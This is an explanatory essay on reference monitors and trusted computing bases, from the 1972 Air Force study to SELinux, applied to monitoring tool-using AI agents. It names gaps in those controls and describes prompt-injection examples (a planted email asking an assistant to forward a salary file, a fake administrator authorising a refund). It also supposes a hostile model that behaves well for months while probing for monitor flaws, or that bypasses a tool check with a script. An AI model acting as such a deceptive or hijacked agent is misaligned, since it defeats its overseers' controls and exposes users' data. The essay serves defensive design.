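# Reference monitors and trusted computing bases as a precedent for wrapping untrusted AI models

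## What are a reference monitor and a trusted computing base?

A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device, another program or anything else in a computer system, and allows only what somebody has authorised. A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system's security rules to hold. Both ideas grew out of American military computing in the 1970s and 1980s, where engineers had to run programs they had no reason to trust. They wanted to do so safely without first finding out whether the programs were harmless.

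People who deploy AI systems now want something similar. A language model may be able to send email or run commands, but its makers cannot fully predict its behaviour. One way to handle this is to leave the model unchanged and put a small, dependable mechanism between it and everything it can affect. The 1972 design is the precedent for this, and most of its vocabulary is still in use.

### Shared machines

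Early computers mostly served one user at a time, so an installation that handled secrets could isolate each job and guard it according to the data it used. The time-sharing systems of the 1960s instead kept several people's programs and data in main memory together, separated only by the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained what this meant for the US Air Force, which had commissioned the study from a panel of specialists from industry, universities and the National Security Agency (NSA).

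The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share a machine, and it wanted many of them to write their own programs, as users of its Data Services Center in the Pentagon already did. Two Air Force commands estimated that less than one percent of the data on their planned systems was classified, but they had to protect all of the data because of it. In practice, they could either clear every user to the highest level of information on the machine or keep separate machines. Anderson guessed that a proper solution might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running the Air Force systems that handled classified data.

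The panel thought the defences against outsiders were adequate on the whole, but it worried about malicious users who are authorised to log in and then write a program to attack the system from inside. It declined to debate these users' motives, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee pose the same technical problem.

On many machines of the period, the hardware kept a record of which stretch of memory belonged to the running program and blocked any reference outside it. But the operating system needed to reach all of memory, so it ran with this check switched off, even while performing a service at a user's request, such as reading from a disk. Often the service routine could not determine which program had called it. A user whose own program could not access a secret file might therefore find a malformed request that led the operating system to fetch it.

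Since the whole operating system had this unlimited reach, a mistake anywhere in it could break its security. Anderson estimated that an operating system of the time had 100,000 instructions or more, too many for anyone to validate. The Air Force also couldn't prove that a system was secure by attacking it. Anderson noted that every known "tiger team" of testers had so far broken in, and even if one had failed, nobody would have known how secure the system was.

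### The panel's answer

The panel proposed moving the checks out of the general operating-system code and into one place. The checks involve subjects and objects. A subject is anything that can act on the system, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything that a subject can act on, such as a file, a printer or a region of memory. A program can be both, since one program can start or stop another.

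The reference monitor is an abstract mechanism that checks every reference by a subject to an object against the references authorised for that subject. It also distinguishes between kinds of reference, so permission to read a file does not include permission to change it. Anderson called the hardware and software that implement the reference monitor the "reference validation mechanism", which can be called the "monitor" for short.

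A policy is the set of rules for which subjects may perform which operations on which objects. It can be written as a matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson took the matrix from a paper that Graham and Denning had published the same year, and traced the monitor itself to their work and Lampson's. The design is neutral between policies, so a monitor that faithfully enforces a foolish policy is still a good monitor. Irvine (1999), in *The Reference Monitor Concept as a Unifying Principle in Computer Security Education*, stresses that an organisation has to supply its own policy, and that the concept does not address whether that policy is sensible.

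The panel set three requirements for any implementation. One is that the monitor must be tamper-proof, meaning that the programs it checks must have no way to alter it, its rules or its records. Anderson considered it self-evident that nobody can vouch for a mechanism that those programs can rewrite.

The monitor must also check every access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) named this requirement complete mediation, and the term is still used. The panel meant the requirement to cover the operating system as well as user programs, but machines of the time suspended their checks when the operating system ran. Anderson concluded that any program exempted from checking becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must itself be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis.

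Finally, verifiability means that the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson equated this with being able to prove it correct. Everything else in the system may be faulty or malicious as long as the monitor works in all cases, so there are no grounds for certifying the system unless someone can establish that the monitor does.

Anderson tested the requirements against a real system, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell 635 computer. The hardware acted as a kind of monitor by confining each user program to its own memory, but most of GCOS ran with that check suspended, so mediation was incomplete. Declaring more of the system to be part of the monitor repairs mediation but makes the monitor harder to verify. If GCOS itself counted as the monitor, the monitor would contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. It was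 not tamper-proof either, since several teams had already broken in. Anderson thought that a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system of the day.

The panel looked to computers that used descriptors for a way to check every reference without making the machine too slow. A descriptor is a short record of what a program may do with a particular object, and the hardware consults the running program's table of descriptors whenever the program refers to an object. An operating-system service could run with the descriptors of the user it was serving, and could then access only what that user could. Most of the operating system would therefore lose its unlimited privilege, and a much smaller body of code, mainly the part that creates and maintains the tables, would have to be exactly right. The Burroughs 6700 was a descriptor machine, but it left some descriptors where user programs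 could reach them, and Anderson judged that this made it very difficult to rule out tampering.

A monitor also depends on facts it cannot produce itself, such as who has logged in and what that person is authorised to do. The panel therefore combined the monitor with the mechanisms that control login and record authorisations, and called the result the security kernel. Later writers use the term more narrowly, often for the implemented monitor alone. Even the kernel depended on the assumption that doors were locked, communication lines were protected and the hardware worked. Anderson also warned that the monitor is a device for containing programs, not a definition of security. Engineers spent the following decades trying to build such kernels, with mixed results.

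### No reading up, no writing down

The Air Force wanted to enforce the military classification system, which is still the standard example of a policy precise enough for a machine to enforce. Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) began the mathematical study of the problem with a general model of a computer system and exact definitions of "security" and "compromise". The Department of Defense (1985) built the resulting rules into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for grading computer systems usually known as the Orange Book.

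In these rules every subject and every object has a security level, which consists of a classification *c* and a set of categories *K*. The classifications run upwards from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. The categories mark special subject areas. One level dominates another when it is at least as high and covers at least the same categories:

(*c*₁, *K*₁) dominates (*c*₂, *K*₂) if and only if *c*₁ ≥ *c*₂ and *K*₁ ⊇ *K*₂.

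A subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's (no reading up), and may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's (no writing down). Leaving categories aside, a program running at the secret level may read a confidential file but not write to it, and may write to a top secret file but not read it. The Department of Defense also cites a theorem that, under this model, a system that starts secure stays secure through any sequence of permitted steps, because each step takes it from one secure state to another.

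The rule against reading up is common sense. The rule against writing down is less obvious, since a general surely has the right to write an unclassified memo, but it guards against the programs that the general uses. A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful while secretly exploiting its user's authorisations for some other end. Suppose that a cleared officer opens a secret document in a text editor, and the editor secretly copies the text into an unclassified file, where the editor's uncleared author can read it. A check on reading would not stop this, because the officer was entitled to read the document, but a check on writing would. The military policy thus already covered the case of an honest user running a malicious program, which is much closer to the worry about AI models than the case of a malicious user is.

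### What must work for the rules to hold

The Orange Book also popularized the term trusted computing base (TCB), which it defines as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce the security policy. It uses a broader term than "security kernel" because it also had to cover systems that had no kernel. If designers had added security to a system afterwards, the mechanisms that enforced the policy might be spread through most of the operating system, all of which would then count as the TCB. Under this definition, correct enforcement also depends on administrators, because even a perfect TCB will apply the policy incorrectly if an administrator enters the wrong clearance for a user.

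Every system with a security policy has a TCB, whether or not anyone has identified it, but the size varies. Wagner's Berkeley lecture notes, *Design Patterns for Building Secure Systems*, offer a practical test: the TCB has to be large enough that nothing outside it can violate security, even by behaving maliciously.

Wagner gives the example of an archive that must keep a copy of every email government officials send, so that nobody can destroy a record later. In one design, the mail program on each official's computer saves a copy to a special directory. The TCB then includes all of those computers, their operating systems and their administrators, any of whom could delete the files. Another design prints each message on a continuous roll of paper in a locked room, with a ratchet that keeps the roll from turning backwards. The TCB is then just the ratchet and the room. It doesn't include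 the printer, because a misbehaving printer cannot wind the paper back to print over an old message. Wagner admits that the paper archive is impractical, but it shows how changing a design can remove the need to trust a component without improving the component itself.

In security engineering, a "trusted" component is one whose failure can break the security policy. The word is not praise, as it is in ordinary speech. A component that will not fail is called "trustworthy". *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's standard textbook, illustrates the difference with an NSA employee caught selling cryptographic keys to a foreign diplomat, who is trusted but not trustworthy. Because security depends on every trusted component, designers in this tradition have aimed to have as few as possible and to make those few trustworthy. An untrusted program may be well behaved,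 but the system is designed so that the policy holds even if the program is not.

### Language models that act

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To let it act, developers surround it with ordinary software called a harness. The model and the harness together make an agent. To trigger an action, the model writes a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool, such as "send mail", and gives the details, such as an address and a message. The harness carries out the tool call and feeds the result back to the model as more text.

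These parts match those of 1972 fairly well. The model corresponds to the untrusted program, and a tool call is its request for access. The harness corresponds to the operating system because it has the permissions to open files and send messages, and uses them for the model. A monitor for an agent belongs between the tool call and its execution.

Controlling an AI model looks easier in one respect than controlling a user program did in 1972. A user program ran directly on the processor and could try to access any location in memory, which is why the panel wanted hardware to intercept each reference. A model's output has no effect until the harness acts on it, so at first sight everything has to pass through a single point.

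In another respect, wrapping a language model is harder than wrapping a conventional program. A conventional program follows instructions its author wrote and treats the documents it opens as data, whereas a language model receives both instructions and documents as text, with no dependable barrier between them. This allows prompt injection, in which an outsider puts text in something the model will read as data, such as an email or web page, and the model follows it as an instruction.

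### An assistant with a mailbox

A small example will make the terms concrete. An office manager has an AI assistant that can read the manager's mailbox, read a folder of documents and send mail. One file in the folder lists everybody's salary and is secret. The manager also keeps a list of contacts, among them colleagues and a few suppliers. The policy fits in a short access matrix:

| Subject | Mailbox | Ordinary files | Salary file | Mail to contacts | Mail to anyone else |
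|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | read, delete | read, change | read, change | send | send |
| Assistant | read | read | read | send | none |

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to tell a supplier that a delivery can come on Thursday. The model writes a tool call with the supplier's address and a one-line message. The harness first passes the request to the monitor. The subject is the assistant, the operation is to send, and the object is mail to this address. The monitor looks up the address in the contact list, which puts the request in the fourth column, where the cell permits sending. The harness then hands the message to the mail server and returns a line of text to the model confirming that the message was sent.

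Suppose a stranger sends the manager an email containing a sentence that asks any AI assistant reading it to forward the salary file to the stranger's address. When the manager asks for a summary of the day's mail, the model reads the sentence and follows it. It first calls a tool to read the salary file, which the policy permits, so the harness returns the contents. It then calls a tool to send those contents to the stranger. The address is not on the contact list, so the request falls in the last column, where the assistant has no permission. The monitor refuses the request, and the harness reports the refusal to the model.

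Nothing had to recognise the email as an attack. But the refusal depended on the contact list, so the list is part of the policy. If the assistant had a tool for adding contacts, it could add the stranger and then send the file, and the monitor would allow it.

By Wagner's test, the TCB for the rule that the assistant sends no mail to strangers contains the monitor, the contact list, the part of the harness that interprets tool calls and routes them through the monitor, and the underlying operating system and mail software. The model is outside the TCB, as the design intended. But a TCB is relative to a goal. If the manager also needs accurate summaries of the mail, nothing in this design checks them except the model itself. For that goal the model is trusted, in the sense that the goal depends on it whether or not it deserves trust.

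The table treats each request separately, so an assistant that is allowed to read the salary file and write to a supplier can put the salaries in the letter. The military rule of no writing down would prevent this. An assistant that could read the secret file would run at the secret level and could not send an uncleared supplier anything, including the harmless note about Thursday's delivery.

### Hijacked and hostile models

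The model in the story of the stranger's email was hijacked, meaning that it followed instructions an outsider had injected but had no harmful goals of its own. A hostile model pursues harmful goals of its own and hides what it is doing. Designers can plan for a hostile model without believing they have one. They assume hostility, as the Air Force panel assumed a malicious user, because a defence that holds under that assumption does not depend on knowing what the model is really like.

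Older security work considered threats similar to both cases. A hijacked model resembles a 1972 operating system, which had real privileges that someone else could turn against its owner with a crafted request, while a hostile model resembles a Trojan horse. The difference doesn't affect the access matrix lookup. The cell for emailing a stranger is empty, meaning the model has no permission to do it, so the monitor refuses the tool call whatever caused it.

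Outside that lookup, a hijacked model and a hostile one differ greatly. Whoever hijacks a model has to get text in front of it, usually without seeing what else the model can see, and the text remains in the mailbox as evidence. A defender can filter incoming text or track where it came from. A hostile model needs no such text. It has already read whatever its user has shown it, it can behave well for months before attacking, and it can keep searching for a flaw in the monitor or a harmful use of the cells that permit it to act. Some defences also rely on the model's help. For example, a harness might prompt the model to judge whether an email looks suspicious before the assistant acts on it. An honest model will often give a useful answer, at least until an injection succeeds, but a hostile model's answer is worthless.

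## How well did the idea work in the systems built on it?

The Air Force was paying for experiments with reference monitors before the 1972 panel reported. Over the next 25 years, laboratories and computer manufacturers produced a few systems that came close to the panel's three requirements, but hardly anyone bought them. The systems failed for quite different reasons, and whether the failures count against the idea depends on those reasons.

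### The first kernels

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a history of these projects by someone who took part in the 1972 panel and later reviewed the Orange Book. One of the earliest projects was a prototype kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer, built by MITRE, a non-profit research centre that advised the Air Force. MITRE wrote an operating system from scratch around the kernel, which was little help to people who already had programs to run.

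Multics looked more promising. MIT had designed this time-sharing system with security as a goal, and Honeywell sold it. It did not implement a reference monitor, but Roger Schell, the Air Force major behind much of this work, persuaded the Pentagon's data centre to buy a version with the military security levels added. The centre used it cautiously, keeping top secret data on a machine whose users all had at least a secret clearance.

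The caution was sensible, because an early assessment found serious vulnerabilities even in Multics. Looking back on that assessment in *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) considered Multics more secure than its contemporaries and than the systems of 2002. They thought the individual flaws mattered much less than the demonstration that malicious software could subvert the protection mechanism itself, for example through a trap door, which is hidden code that lets its author bypass the checks.

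Schell's larger plan, Project Guardian, was to rebuild Multics around a true security kernel. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully supported the project. Its funding collapsed by 1976, when the redesign had barely begun. The project was the most ambitious attempt to follow the panel's advice, but it ended too early to show whether the advice was practical.

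The NSA paid the research institute SRI to study a Provably Secure Operating System. Walker, who had managed much of the Defense Department's research, wrote in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* (1980) that the study produced a preliminary design and a method for writing specifications that later projects used widely. The study did not produce a working system.

The next group of projects tried to keep existing software running. Ford Aerospace began building the Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) in 1978, to be compatible with Unix on the PDP-11/70. In Walker's description, the kernel is a small but complete operating system that runs directly on the hardware, starts programs and checks every access. An emulator above it translates the requests that Unix programs normally make into requests to the kernel. A mistake in the emulator might crash a program, but it could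 not give the program access to a file that the kernel would refuse to open.

The kernel's minimum size depended partly on the machine. On the PDP-11, devices such as disks could write to memory without going through the processor's checks. The software that operated those devices could therefore break any rule, so designers had to put all of it in the kernel. Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) had extra hardware that checked devices' memory access too, so its designers could leave the device software outside the kernel.

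Designers also learned that a small program is not necessarily a simple one. In his memoir *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer, who helped draft the Orange Book, recalls companies that limited the length of each module of code. Their programmers complied by stopping a module partway through its task and calling another to finish it, which made the program harder to follow. Dividing code into separately protected parts also slowed the machine, which tempted designers to put more code in one privileged block. In the Orange Book, Schaefer and his colleagues replaced the panel's "small enough" with a requirement that the monitor be simple enough in organisation to analyse and test completely.

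### Grades for commercial products

The Defense Department bought most of its computers from ordinary manufacturers and could not afford to maintain its own operating systems. Walker admitted that the department had asked those manufacturers for trusted systems for years without being able to define one. In 1980 the department planned to use KSOS and KVM, a kernel-based version of IBM's VM/370, to prove that such systems were possible. Manufacturers would then build their own, and Walker expected them to find a large and growing market.

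The Orange Book, published in August 1983, supplied the missing definition as a ranked set of classes. The table lists the main additions in each class, the systems that the government's evaluators had in mind in 1982, and the number of evaluations completed from 1984 to 1998. The examples and counts come from Lipner, and the counts include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Main additions | Example expected in 1982 | Evaluations |
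|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users control access to their own files | Unix | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, clearing of reused storage | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels, no reading up, no writing down | A modified GCOS | 28 |
| B2 | Formal policy model, structured design | The Pentagon's Multics | 6 |
| B3 | A full reference monitor | The Multics that Project Guardian would have built | 5 |
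| A1 | Formal specification and proof of the design | KSOS, KVM, SCOMP | 4 |

B3 was the lowest rating that required a vendor to meet all three of the 1972 requirements. This included removing from the TCB anything not needed for protection. The vendor also had to provide a way to restart after a crash without losing protection.

A1 added almost no new protective features but required better evidence that the existing ones worked. The vendor had to write a formal specification of what the TCB did, prove that the specification was consistent with the security policy, and argue less formally that the code matched the specification. Walker had rated errors in the specification and errors in the code as the two greatest risks in a trusted system, so A1 required proof against only the first. Early drafts included an A2 class for systems with verified code, but the published book moved this to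 a section on future possibilities. The first proof that a general-purpose kernel's code matched its specification came in 2009, for seL4.

Vendors were expected to start at C2 and move up. The evaluation staff nicknamed B1 "training wheels" because they assumed vendors would soon move on to the real work in the higher classes. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and by 1990 Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems that had passed at those levels.

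The evaluations were partly to blame. Lipner describes vendors who had helped shape the criteria and thought they understood them, but then found that evaluators read them differently. Evaluators and vendors argued in an online forum that accumulated more than 2,500 entries. One entry defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded extensive design documents even for C2 products, and vendors hired people to write documents that their programmers did not use.

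### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on an A1 system for its VAX computers. The system was a virtual machine monitor, which is software that runs several operating systems on one computer as if each had the machine to itself. In the early 1970s, a team from IBM and the System Development Corporation had tested the security of an earlier virtual machine monitor, the one in VM/370, which was small and well structured for its time. Schaefer reports that the team soon gained full control of it, and that many of the weaknesses they exploited were not coding mistakes.

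Digital's kernel treated each virtual machine as a subject with a security level and each virtual disk as an object. Suppose one virtual machine runs at the secret level and another at the unclassified level, both using VMS, the standard VAX operating system. The secret machine can read an unclassified disk but cannot write to it, and the unclassified machine cannot open a secret disk. The kernel can enforce this without any information about the files, users or programs inside either machine.

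As a result, VMS was outside the TCB for the military policy. A malicious copy of VMS in the secret machine could destroy every file there but could not write them to a disk that the unclassified machine could read. The kernel did not protect two users of the same virtual machine from each other, so that protection still depended on VMS.

The VAX processor had not been designed for this. VMS used all four of the processor's privilege levels, but the kernel needed the highest for itself, so the engineers ran the two most privileged parts of VMS together at the second-highest level. Some VAX instructions also revealed or changed privileged information without passing control to the kernel, which would have prevented it from checking every access. Digital changed the microcode, the processor's internal program for carrying out instructions, so that these instructions did pass control to the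 kernel.

The engineers arranged the kernel in layers, so that analysts could examine each layer by referring only to the layers beneath it. It still had tens of thousands of statements, far fewer than GCOS but too many for anyone at the time to prove correct line by line. It was fast enough for Digital's developers to do their own work in virtual machines running on it. Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) later drew lessons from the project about layering, minimisation and verification in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*.

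Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because it saw too small a market, and never sold the system. IBM had similarly built a version of the Xenix operating system for class B2, then given it to a security consultancy instead of continuing to market it. The VAX kernel is good evidence that a monitor could run ordinary operating systems at a usable speed, but much weaker evidence that such a monitor would withstand attack, since the evaluation never finished and the system never had years of customer use.

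### Programs exempt from the rules

The military rules also caused problems that more money would not have solved. A backup program, for example, has to read files at every security level, so the rules require it to run at the highest. To restore a confidential file, it must write that file at the confidential level, but the rules forbid writing to a lower level. The administrator can either do without restored files or exempt the program from the rule.

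Designers called the exempt programs trusted subjects, or trusted processes. The Orange Book's classes assumed that systems would have some. NCSC, which ran the evaluations, included sections on identifying exemptions and using them responsibly in its official guidance, *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (1992). By the 1972 panel's reasoning, each exempt program counts as part of the security mechanism. If a kernel has 20,000 lines and an exempt mail program has 100,000, analysts have 120,000 lines to check.

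ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built in the late 1960s, suggests what it was like to use a system without exemptions. It gave each new file a security level at least as high as that of every file the author had opened during the session. Only people with access to all of those files could read the new one. Schaefer, who flew to the Pentagon week after week to help ADEPT-50 users, recalls that people would create or edit a file, close it and find that they could no longer open it. The restrictions often built up until only the author was on a file's access list.

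Email was harder still. The Naval Research Laboratory studied a military message system built on the Bell–LaPadula rules and, according to Lipner's summary, found it almost unusable and difficult to use securely. Under the rules, a user who has just read a secret message cannot send an unclassified reply, however harmless. People could not work without exemptions from the rules, and critics of the model pointed out that its mathematical guarantee did not cover those exemptions.

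Some trusted subjects could have quite narrow jobs. One early use planned for KSOS was the Guard, which passed questions from a less classified database to a more classified one and returned the answers. A person or program removed sensitive material from each answer, and a security officer then decided whether it could go to the lower system. The kernel ensured that every answer went through the officer, but the system still relied on the officer to judge whether an answer was harmless.

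The office assistant from the earlier example is in the same position when it has read the salary file and has to send a supplier the note about Thursday's delivery. A person or a program has to decide whether the note contains any salaries. If the language model decides, it becomes a trusted subject and therefore part of the TCB, which the design was supposed to keep it out of.

### The debate of 1997

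By the late 1990s, some researchers wanted to abandon the concept. In May 1997 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading research conference, opened with a formal debate. Blakley and Kienzle (1997), in *Some weaknesses of the TCB model*, set out the case that the TCB was "fundamentally flawed" as a basis for secure systems and that people should stop using it to justify security architectures. Zurko (1997) reports the speeches in *Panels at the 1997 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*.

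Bob Blakley of IBM argued that buyers could not judge an evaluation because they received only a mass of censored technical documents. He said assurance was expensive and delayed products in a business that competed on price, and a C2 version of IBM's OS/2 had not looked profitable. Even a good TCB needed its designer, certifier and administrator to agree on what to protect, but companies were full of internal disputes and many machines had no administrator except their user.

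Blakley also objected, on technical grounds, that a TCB has to define the objects it protects and the operations it controls, while each new application brings its own. A database, for instance, has tables and queries that an operating system does not define. If the database has to enforce rules about them, it becomes part of the TCB, so the TCB grows with each installation like this and does not stay minimal.

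Darrell Kienzle, of the University of Virginia, thought that the TCB suited custom-built, isolated machines whose users shared an outlook, and that such machines were disappearing. A single policy for everyone made sense on those machines, but less sense for a company that might have to share a system with a competitor. He also thought that software had become so large that verifying it was virtually impossible.

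William Shockley, an independent consultant, replied that poor sales do not show that a design is unsound. A free market also fails to pay for enough research, and customers were already spending billions on virus checkers and firewalls to make up for weak operating systems. James Downey, of the Naval Postgraduate School, added that ordinary buyers did not need to understand the evidence because independent bodies could assess it for them, as they do for airline safety.

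Shockley addressed the problem of the growing TCB by arguing that each policy has its own TCB, so everything may belong to some TCB without any one TCB containing everything. On this view, the database is part of the TCB for rules about tables, but the operating system's rules about files can still hold if the database is faulty or malicious. This is a good answer to the charge that the kernel's guarantees disappear whenever someone installs a program. But anyone who cares about the tables still has to trust the database, which is no easier to verify than before.

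Several people in the audience objected that the critics had chosen a weak target. Marvin Schaefer said that they had equated the TCB with C2, which an attacker could defeat easily. Paul Karger pointed out that the original theory had considered C2 systems hopelessly insecure. Peter Neumann asked where the TCB was in the 60 million lines of code planned for the Star Wars missile defence programme. Shockley answered that if engineers build a system first and look for its TCB afterwards, the TCB will be the whole system.

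The audience began roughly evenly divided between support, opposition and neutrality. In the final vote, 66 people supported Blakley and Kienzle's motion and 117 opposed it. Security specialists were perhaps unlikely to reject one of their field's founding ideas, and the vote did not help TCBs sell. But the arguments do support the majority on the narrower question. Most of the motion's case concerned price, administration and the limits of a single policy, and its technical objection applied mainly to the hope that one small TCB could serve every purpose.

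### Checks that sit on sand

The following year, Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the NSA (1998) defended secure operating systems on different grounds in *The Inevitability of Failure*. They worried that the industry was building security into applications such as web browsers while leaving the operating systems underneath as weak as before.

They divided an application's access control into a decider, which determines whether to permit a request, and an enforcer, which queries the decider and carries out its decision. If both run as ordinary programs, malicious software on the same machine can alter either one, change the stored rules, impersonate the decider to send the enforcer false permissions, or reach the protected object without going through the enforcer. The application cannot prevent these attacks by checking more carefully, because it relies on the operating system to protect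 its own code and files.

Java was the most topical example Loscocco and colleagues gave. Browsers ran Java programs from the web inside a sandbox meant to keep them away from the user's files. But the sandbox was itself an application that kept its code and rules in ordinary files, and parts of it ran outside Java's safety checks. Faults in the sandbox had already led to security violations. The researchers also argued that the line between data and code was disappearing, since a user could run hostile code just by opening what looked like a document.

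They wanted operating systems to enforce mandatory rules, which only an administrator can change, regardless of what users or their programs did. Such rules could force all data travelling between two programs to pass through a particular checker, and stop anything else from altering the checker. They could also give each trusted application only the privileges it needed. That would make exempt programs less dangerous, although a program whose job was to release secrets could still release the wrong ones.

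The paper argues from reasoning and examples in earlier work, and reports no trial of a secure operating system against an ordinary one. The reasoning is still hard to fault, because it applies the 1972 requirements to the checker itself. It also applies to an AI agent whose monitor is a few lines of code in the harness, if the model can run commands on the same machine. Loscocco and colleagues did not claim that the operating system could do everything. An online shop might still need its own software to require a digital signature on each order, since the operating system can't distinguish orders from other data.

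### What survived

The features required by the lower Orange Book ratings, such as individual logins, owner-set file permissions and audit logs, did become common. From 1987, government policy required agencies that handled national security information to move to C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92", and most large vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway.

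Vendors mostly dropped the formal models, the proofs and the military levels. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers would not use mandatory controls, and in 2014 an updated SCOMP was the only high-assurance system from the period still on sale. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a 2005 overview of systems that hold several levels of classified data, blames high development costs and the small number of users. It adds that even the military and intelligence customers who most wanted these systems rarely got the degree of security they sought.

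The government eventually lost faith in its own evaluations as well. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book around 1999. By then, independent researchers were finding flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better under attack than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost. This is strong evidence against the evaluations but weaker evidence against reference monitors, since few of the evaluated products were designed to be one.

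The few strong systems also did not protect the government as a whole, since a secure kernel does little to protect work done on other systems. In *NetTop Eight Years Later*, Meushaw and Simard recall that the NSA's most senior advisory board warned in 1999 that the protection of sensitive systems had declined dramatically over the previous decade, even though the evaluation programme had led to numerous high-assurance platforms.

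Mandatory control returned with a different policy. Loscocco and colleagues thought that earlier products had failed partly because they built in one fixed set of military rules, so the NSA team developed a design that let administrators write their own. That design led to SELinux, an extension of the Linux operating system. Lipner saw little use of it outside national security as of 2014, but Android phones have enforced SELinux rules on all their programs since version 5.0, released late that year. Android's rules limit what each program can reach, instead of separating secret from top secret information, so that a compromised media player, for example, cannot take over the phone. Writing such rules takes considerable effort, and the Linux kernel that enforces them has millions of lines of code, far more than the 1972 panel would have accepted.

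## Can every action of an AI agent be made to pass through the monitor?

The office assistant in the earlier example could act only through a few tools, so a monitor between the model and those tools could check everything it did. Many agents also have a more general tool that runs any command the model writes. Suppose the manager adds one so that the assistant can convert spreadsheets. The assistant can then send mail either by calling the mail tool or by writing a short script that sends the message through the mail server and having the harness run it.

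Complete mediation requires the monitor to check the message either way. Whether it can depends on where the developers put the check. The table shows the information available to a check in each of four places when the model tries to write to a stranger.

| Place of the check | Mail tool call | Script that sends mail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing; no check takes place | Nothing; no check takes place |
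| Mail tool | The recipient and the message | Nothing; the script doesn't use the tool |
| Operating system | A connection to the mail server | A connection to the mail server |
| Isolation boundary | A connection to the mail server, if the tool runs inside | A connection to the mail server |

### Rules in the prompt

Developers often put a rule in the prompt, which here means the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. The assistant's prompt might tell it to send mail only to people on the contact list. An honest model will usually obey, and may realise that the rule covers scripts too. But nothing intercepts a forbidden tool call or script, so if the model writes one anyway, the harness carries it out.

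*Securing AI agents*, by sasylabs, gives the example of a customer-service agent whose prompt forbids refunds above $100 without a manager's approval. A customer sends a message claiming to be the system administrator and authorising a $5,000 refund. The model reads the rule and the message together, so the message influences whether the model applies the rule to it. In an ordinary web application, separate code makes that decision from stored records, regardless of how the customer phrases the request.

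In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) judged common defences by the 1972 panel's three requirements and found that a rule in the prompt meets none of them. The model may disregard the rule, so mediation is not complete. Injected text can override the rule, so it is not tamper-proof. Nobody can verify how a neural network will respond to it. Training a model to rank some instructions above others partly met the mediation requirement and failed the other two. A prompt rule is no defence against a hostile model, but it is still worth writing because an honest model will then make fewer requests that a real monitor has to refuse.

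### Checks in the tools

A check inside the mail tool, or in the harness code that calls it, has the best information. It receives the recipient and the message as separate fields and can look the recipient up in the contact list.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a general check of this kind. The software modifies the code libraries through which agents call models, so that each tool call waits for a decision. It searches the call for 22 patterns typical of known attacks, applies the developer's policies, and can hold a risky call until a person approves it. It blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own collection, wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, and typically added about eight milliseconds of delay. But Yuan and colleagues exclude any action that does not go through a modified library. The check would receive the command that starts the mail script, and perhaps the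 script's text, but not the connection the script then makes.

Reading the script in advance is a poor substitute, because the same action can be programmed in endless ways. Li and colleagues note that a filter that blocks the usual command for deleting files does not stop a line of Python that deletes them.

Developers can also put the check in a gateway, a separate server between the agent and its tools. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed standard for such checks, points out that the agent's code cannot skip a gateway if the network sends all tool traffic through it. But a gateway does not cover shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), access to local files or direct connections to other machines.

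In the design that sasylabs describes, developers have to verify that every action with outside effects reaches the monitor and that the monitor's decisions match the policy. Putting the check in the tools makes the decisions easier to verify, because a tool call explicitly specifies the requested action. But it also makes it harder to ensure that every action reaches the monitor, because developers can forget to add the check to a new tool.

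### Checks beneath the agent

The mail tool and the script must both request a network connection from the operating system's kernel through a system call. A check on system calls therefore covers both routes if both programs run on the machine. Tether, a research system, traces an agent's actions at the system-call level.

The kernel receives much less information about the purpose of a request. As Errico puts it, the kernel receives operations such as "connect" and "write", not "send email", and encryption usually hides the contents, so it cannot distinguish the note about Thursday's delivery from a copy of the salary file. It can still identify which program is making a request. If it lets only the mail tool connect to the mail server, the script has to go through that tool, where a check can read the recipient. Loscocco and colleagues recommended this division of labour.

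The isolation boundary is the edge of the sandbox or virtual machine in which the whole agent runs. AWS Labs, part of Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a typical arrangement in which a program called gVisor handles the agent's system calls so that they do not reach the host's kernel directly, and a filter limits outgoing traffic to a list of approved destinations. Another research system, KAIROS, places its monitor at the boundary of a virtual machine. As with the VAX security kernel, the boundary can be enforced without any knowledge of the files and programs inside, but the control is just as coarse. If the mail server is on the approved list, the agent can send any message that the server will accept.

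Some agents run only partly inside a sandbox. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, gives the agent a sandbox in which to run commands but keeps the agent's own process on the host. The mail script would run inside the sandbox, but a mail tool built into the agent's process would run outside it and need its own check.

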